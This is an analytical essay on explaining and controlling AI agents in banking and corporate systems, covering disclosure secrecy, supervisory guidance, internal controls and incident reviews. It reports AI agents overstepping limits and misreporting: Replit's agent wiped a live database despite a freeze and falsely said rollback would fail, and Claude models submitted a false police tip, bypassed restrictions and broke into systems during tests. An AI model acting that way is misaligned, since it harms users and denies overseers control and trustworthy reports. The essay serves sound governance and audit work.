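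The student's version is short, but it must not be false. If the bank blamed a technical fault, he might wait for a repair instead of asking for his rent money. A lawyer in each country needs to check the exact wording, since even the word "review" may reveal too much in some countries.

The letter's wording can also reveal the report if the bank uses it only after filing one, because anyone who knows the bank's habits can then work out what it means. The bank therefore has to send the same letter for other blocks, such as those for missing identity documents. Those customers could lawfully be told the reason, but they have to wait for it so that somebody else's report stays secret. If the bank promptly gave reasons in every other case, withholding one would reveal the report.

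Agents create new ways to leak the existence of a suspicious activity report, which a bank must keep secret from the customer it concerns. A customer-service agent that can read "report filed" in the customer's file might disclose it in answer to a clever question, or hint at it by refusing to discuss a block on the account. A lending agent that read the same entry might refuse the customer a loan for a reason the bank could not lawfully put in the refusal notice. The safest solution is to store the report and anything that refers to it where neither agent can read them. In the US, the ban on disclosure does not cover the underlying transactions, so other staff and agents can still use those.

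The EU's new regulation limits the secrecy somewhat. When a bank's decision comes from an automated process or an AI system, the customer will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report. Decisions to refuse or end a business relationship will also need meaningful human intervention. The student might get an explanation of the block but not of the report, and it is hard to see how a bank could separate the two when both rest on the same 11 payments. Article 86 of the AI Act would not help him either, because Annex III does not list banks' money-laundering checks.

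### Less explainability in return for other safeguards

Some supervisors are willing to accept a less explainable system if it performs better and the bank adds other safeguards. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations* (2025) supports this trade-off where a firm manages the risks properly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it suggests limiting complex AI to certain kinds of exposure or setting a minimum for the model's output.

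The FSB took a similar view in June. It said that better predictions may justify using a less explainable model for fraud detection, for example, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting may warrant more explanation. Its "compensating controls" include narrower limits on use, stress tests, more validation, closer human oversight and comparison with a second "challenger" model.

The case for this approach is strong in financial crime. Criminals adapt to simple rules, so a bank that insists on a simple model may miss fraud that a more complex one would catch. Explanation methods are also imperfect. The FSB warned that their results can depend on assumptions and on correlations in the data, and advised against relying on a single method. A measured error rate may be better evidence that a system works than a plausible explanation of its decisions.

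Critics reply that customers pay for the trade and get no reasons. Good average performance can hide this cost. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts involve real money laundering, and that the agent blocks the account in 95% of those cases and in 2% of the others. The number of blocked customers is

0.95 × 100 + 0.02 × 9,900 = 95 + 198 = 293.

The agent is right about 98% of the alerts, but about two-thirds of the customers it blocks have done nothing wrong. Even if further testing measured that share more precisely, the bicycle seller still wouldn't know whether he was blocked by mistake, and he would have nothing to contest.

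A less explainable model may not perform better. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently do better, its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, and its complexity made it harder to assess. The bank postponed it and kept the old model. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a bank should demonstrate the improvement before giving up explainability for it.

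For agents, much of the dispute depends on what someone wants explained. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model turns its input into an action, and the trade-off with performance applies mainly to that question. A good record of the agent's run is enough to show that 11 strangers paid the student, that the money left within hours and that rule 7 allowed a block, and keeping this record does not make the agent less accurate. A bank can therefore use a model it cannot fully explain and still require a justification for every action.

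It also seems better to set the required level of explanation by action than by business area, although the FSB's examples of fraud and credit might suggest setting it by area. Fraud detection includes both flagging a payment for a colleague to look at and blocking a customer's access to their money. An opaque score may be enough for a flag, but a block needs specific facts that an investigator can check. Where the law prevents the customer from seeing those facts, the person with the strongest reason to find a mistake cannot look for one, so the bank should have somebody outside the investigating team review every block that lasts more than a day or so.

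If other controls cannot contain the risk of an unexplainable system, the FSB's draft advises firms to consider a more explainable one, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. To block accounts, a firm could use a fixed rule, such as pausing transfers when money from more than five new senders leaves an account within a day. An investigator could explain that rule in one sentence, but criminals would soon learn to stay within the limit.

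## Enterprise automation

Many of the changes agents make inside a company never reach a customer. When an agent alters software, a database, an access right or a purchase order, often no individual has a legal right to know why. The people who ask are managers, auditors, business customers with a contract, and whoever investigates failures. They can usually see much more than the student with the blocked account could, if the company kept the records or secured access to its vendors' records.

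Staff records are the main exception. If an agent changes an employee's grade and her pay falls, she may have rights under data-protection law. Annex III to the AI Act also covers AI used for decisions on promotion, dismissal and terms of work. A company may therefore have to explain some of an agent's edits to the person affected and others only to its auditor.

### Internal controls and an agent's authority

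Internal controls are the rules and checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. US securities law requires listed companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets are "in accordance with management's general or specific authorization". Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must also assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies need an outside auditor's opinion on them.

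Lawmakers wrote these rules with employees in mind, but justifying an agent's action requires evidence similar to what the test of authorization requires. Applying each familiar control to an agent means asking what the agent was allowed to do.

| Control | What it means for people | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Nobody can both create a supplier and pay it | Could one agent, or two agents that share a login, do both? |
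| Change approval | Somebody other than the programmer approves a change before release | Who approved this exact change, and did the agent alter it afterwards? |
| Access review | Managers regularly confirm who still needs which rights | Does the agent's current work need each right it holds? |
| Controls over financial reporting | Staff reconcile accounts and investigate differences | Did the agent find the cause of a difference, or only post an entry that removed it? |

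Suppose a manager tells an agent to give a new purchasing clerk "the same access as Tom". Tom used to work in accounts payable and can still release payments, because nobody removed that right when he moved. The agent copies all his rights, so the new clerk can both place an order and pay for it. The agent can truthfully explain that it gave her the same access as Tom, as requested, but nobody authorised that combination for her. To detect the problem, the agent would have needed a list of forbidden combinations.

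Splitting a task between two agents may achieve less than splitting it between two people. Suppose one agent prepares payments, another approves them, and each misses 5% of fraudulent invoices. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of fraudulent invoices get past both. If the agents run on the same model and fail on the same invoices, 5% get past both.

Agents also complicate how auditors test controls. Auditors can test an automated control lightly because ordinary software does the same thing every time until somebody changes it, but an agent may behave differently even when nobody has changed it. If the auditor tests the agent like a human control and examines 25 cases, 25 clean results are still compatible with an error rate of about 11%. This is another reason to let ordinary software enforce the controls that matter.

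### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

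The public evidence consists mainly of screenshots that Lemkin posted on X, in which the agent admitted that it had broken the freeze and wrote that it had "panicked" when a query returned no data. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days. It told him that he could not restore the database by rolling back to an earlier state, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

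These statements deserve different amounts of trust. Lemkin could check the admission about the freeze against his own instructions and the claim about recovery by trying it, but nobody could check whether the model had "panicked". It produced that word afterwards, in answer to an angry user, and the word is at least as likely to reflect how people write apologies as anything that happened before the command. An incident reviewer who recorded it as the cause would not have explained the incident.

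Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything, and a postmortem.

The public material does not establish why the agent treated an empty result as a reason to act, but Replit could fix the main fault without knowing this. The freeze existed only as a sentence in a conversation, and no software enforced it. The agent could both write changes and apply them to live data, so the system lacked what internal control calls change approval. The agent's false claim about the rollback points to another missing check, since the hosting software could have shown Lemkin directly whether a restore point existed.

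### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and systems. Claude submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data and tools, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal and did not name the organisations.

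According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The agent submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

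So the police had a record of the event from the first day, and their system had sorted it correctly, but they had no sign that an AI company's test had produced it. If agents identified themselves in the forms they send, recipients could tell a malfunctioning agent from a prankster and would know whom to call.

Fortune's account doesn't include an explanation from the agent. The agent may have mistaken the form for practice material, since its whole task was to make up examples. Researchers could test this by replaying the task and telling the agent plainly that submissions reach real people. The submission was unjustified whatever the cause, because the agent had no information about a murder and nobody had authorised it to contact the police.

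Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip seems to fit this poorly, as there is no sign that anything stood in the agent's way, and it had no instruction to stop before pressing "submit". Anthropic's remedy fits both kinds of case better. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that the company thinks clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that vague tasks are common in real use, so training and automatic classifiers must also help. Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

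A company's own logs can contain serious incidents that its first search misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

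That search found no other case as severe as the four. But Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe, and a search for break-ins can miss a false tip on a web form. To find unwanted submissions, a company has to search for submissions specifically, which takes a single query if its log has a field for actions that send data to an outside site.

### Checking runs against company procedures

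A company can also check every run against its written procedures, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces a tool for this called AgentPex. A language model reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and extracts explicit rules, such as forbidden sequences of tool calls. It also predicts, from the user's request, which steps the run should contain. In separate calls, the model then compares the finished run with each set of rules and gives scores out of 100.

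In one run, an airline customer asked an agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two and got full marks on the benchmark because the database ended up correct. AgentPex scored the run 85, partly because the agent never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. In a live system, where a cancellation can fail without an error message, the agent might have wrongly told the customer that the bookings were cancelled.

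The researchers tested 424 customer-service runs by three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which occurred 449 times and often did no harm. More seriously, in seven instances o4-mini changed accounts without first checking the customer's identity. The three models succeeded at similar rates, between 37.5% and 41.4%, so a company that compared only outcomes would have missed this difference. The results do not show that the agents meant to break rules, although the paper's title suggests they did.

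Human reviewers checked 13 of the violations AgentPex flagged and found no false alarms, but with so few checks, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. They reviewed only two runs that AgentPex had passed, which gives little evidence about what it misses. By design, AgentPex also checks only for what the agent's instructions state. If a company keeps its change-approval policy in a manual that the agent never receives, AgentPex will not check whether a change was approved.

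How a company words a rule affects whether an agent follows it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared an agent's behaviour in a randomised trial with its instructions. The agent's behaviour shifted in line with rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply. It was also told not to be overly agreeable, but still offered praise or validation in about a third of its turns. The agent's job was to help people reflect, but the lesson probably carries over to database work, where "create a backup and record its number before deleting a table" is easier to follow and check than "be careful with production data".

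The threshold for an alarm is also a choice. The checklist in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent runs, covers skipped checks before irreversible actions, missing confirmations and reports of success after an error. It tells the judging model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, because a missed risk is worse than a false alarm. That rule makes sense for deletions, but applying it to routine edits could produce more false alarms than a reviewer can handle.

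### Errors that pass between agents

Procedure checks look at what an agent did, so they can miss a run in which every step is normal but the data is wrong. Suppose three agents follow the purchasing procedure, but the first swaps two columns when it reads a supplier's quote for 40 chairs at 120 euros each. The second drafts a purchase order for 120 chairs at 40 euros each. The third compares the total with the budget and approves the order, because the swap leaves the total unchanged at 4,800 euros.

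Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how often this kind of thing happens once an error is present. Their agents answered 32 questions about attached files, such as spreadsheets, scanned documents and recordings. The researchers ran each task normally, then again after damaging the information taken from the file, for example by swapping columns or adding scanning errors. They compared the sequences of steps in the two runs:

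d = (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

Adding six steps to a three-step run gives d = 6/9 ≈ 0.67, and identical sequences give d = 0. Repeating undamaged runs gave an average d of 0.05, so most larger differences came from the damage.

| Result across 614 pairs of runs | Share |
|---|---|
| Same steps, different result | 15.3% |
| Different steps, same result | 40.3% |
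| Different steps and different result | 39.9% |
| No change in either | 4.5% |

The top row shows the dangerous case for anyone who relies on explanations. In one such run, a watermark on an image led the agents to omit entries from a list, while the choice of agents and tools stayed the same. An explanation built from the sequence of steps would be identical for the correct and faulty runs.

Runs with silent errors also used about as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as undamaged runs, so a limit on spending or retries would not have stopped them. Of the runs that used more than twice the normal number of tokens, 16.3% were correct, so using more tokens did not guarantee recovery. The researchers planted every error, so 15.3% is not the rate at which systems in actual use fail. They also tested only one arrangement of agents and expect the rates to differ in others.

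The practical remedy is to check content wherever one agent hands data to another. In the chair example, software could compare the unit price with the catalogue, or compare both columns with the original quote. The second check requires the run record to keep the quote itself along with the extracted figures. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test that a company could copy. The test introduces an error at the first of four agents and tracks how far the error travels along the chain, so any fault in a later agent's output must have crossed a hand-over. Each combination of five scenarios and three levels of protection is repeated 20 times, for 300 runs in all.

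### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework for agentic AI, which Singapore launched in January 2026, gives official guidance for every sector. It is voluntary, though organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. The table applies the framework's four parts to an invented agent that manages employees' access rights.

| Part of the framework | For an agent that grants access rights |
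|---|---|
| Assess and limit risks beforehand | It may grant ordinary rights, but not administrator rights or the right to release payments |
| Make people meaningfully accountable | A named manager answers for it and approves unusual combinations of rights |
| Use technical controls and processes | The company tests whole runs, introduces the agent gradually and monitors it |
| Help end users act responsibly | Employees know what the agent can do and whom to contact if it makes a mistake |

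The part about limiting risks beforehand is the most relevant to the two incidents. IMDA tells companies to consider whether an agent can only read or can also write, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Companies would therefore treat a coding agent that can read a production database differently from one that can delete it, and an agent that fills in a form differently from one that sends it.

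The framework lets each company set most of its own thresholds, as the FSB's practices do for banks. It is useful to a company that wants a list of decisions to make before deploying an agent, but less useful to an auditor who needs a minimum standard to hold the company to.

### When several firms supply the parts

Replit could fix its problem quickly because it supplied the agent, the hosting and the database. If Lemkin had bought these from three firms, each might have said that its product worked as designed, as the vendors in the supplier run could.

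The break-ins that Anthropic investigated involved that kind of split. An outside partner had built the security tests, and Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. According to CyberScoop, the partner's setup error had left the machines connected. Anthropic had passed on the false statement without checking it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promises to check its vendors more rigorously.

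That is a good rule for preventing a repeat, because each firm repairs whatever it controls without waiting for the others to admit fault, but it does not determine who pays. The company that deploys the agent will usually have to answer to customers first. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Whether the company can recover the money from a supplier depends largely on its contracts.

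A contract for an agent should therefore settle some things that ordinary software contracts often leave out:

- which parts of the run record each supplier keeps, and how soon it must hand them over after an incident
- how much notice the customer gets before a supplier changes the model
- whether a supplier must warn all its customers when it finds a fault at one of them

For financial systems, companies already rely on reports in which an independent auditor assesses a vendor's controls over several months. Such a report can show that a vendor generally restricts access to its customers' data, but companies still need access to the log to see what the agent did in one disputed run.

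### What low-risk work can afford

Detailed explanations can cost more than the automation saves. Suppose an agent that sorts support tickets makes one mistake per 1,000 tickets, and each mistake costs the company 200 euros. The expected loss is 20 cents per ticket. If an employee who costs 30 euros an hour spends two minutes reading the explanation for each ticket, the reading costs one euro per ticket, five times the expected loss from mistakes.

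The objection is right for work like this, and nobody should routinely read those explanations. Checking is more worthwhile when a mistake would be more costly. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a database worth 500,000 euros, the expected loss is 50 euros per run, which would pay for a good deal of checking.

Running automated checks costs much less than having people review the results. AgentPex cost about 1.9 US cents per run, or 38 dollars a day for 2,000 runs. If it flagged 83% of those runs, as it did with Claude's successful ones, and somebody spent two minutes on each flagged run, the reviews would take 55 hours a day. Sharma and colleagues warn of this workload and suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates. For example, a company could send skipped identity checks to a person at once and only keep a count of message-format breaches.

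It is harder to know which work is low-risk. Inventing practice tasks for random web pages and a nine-day-old trial app would both have looked harmless on almost any risk form. In both cases the danger came from what the agent could reach. It is therefore safer to grade an agent by the most damaging action its access allows than by its intended task. Removing that access is often the easiest option, and a plain log without routine explanations may then be enough.
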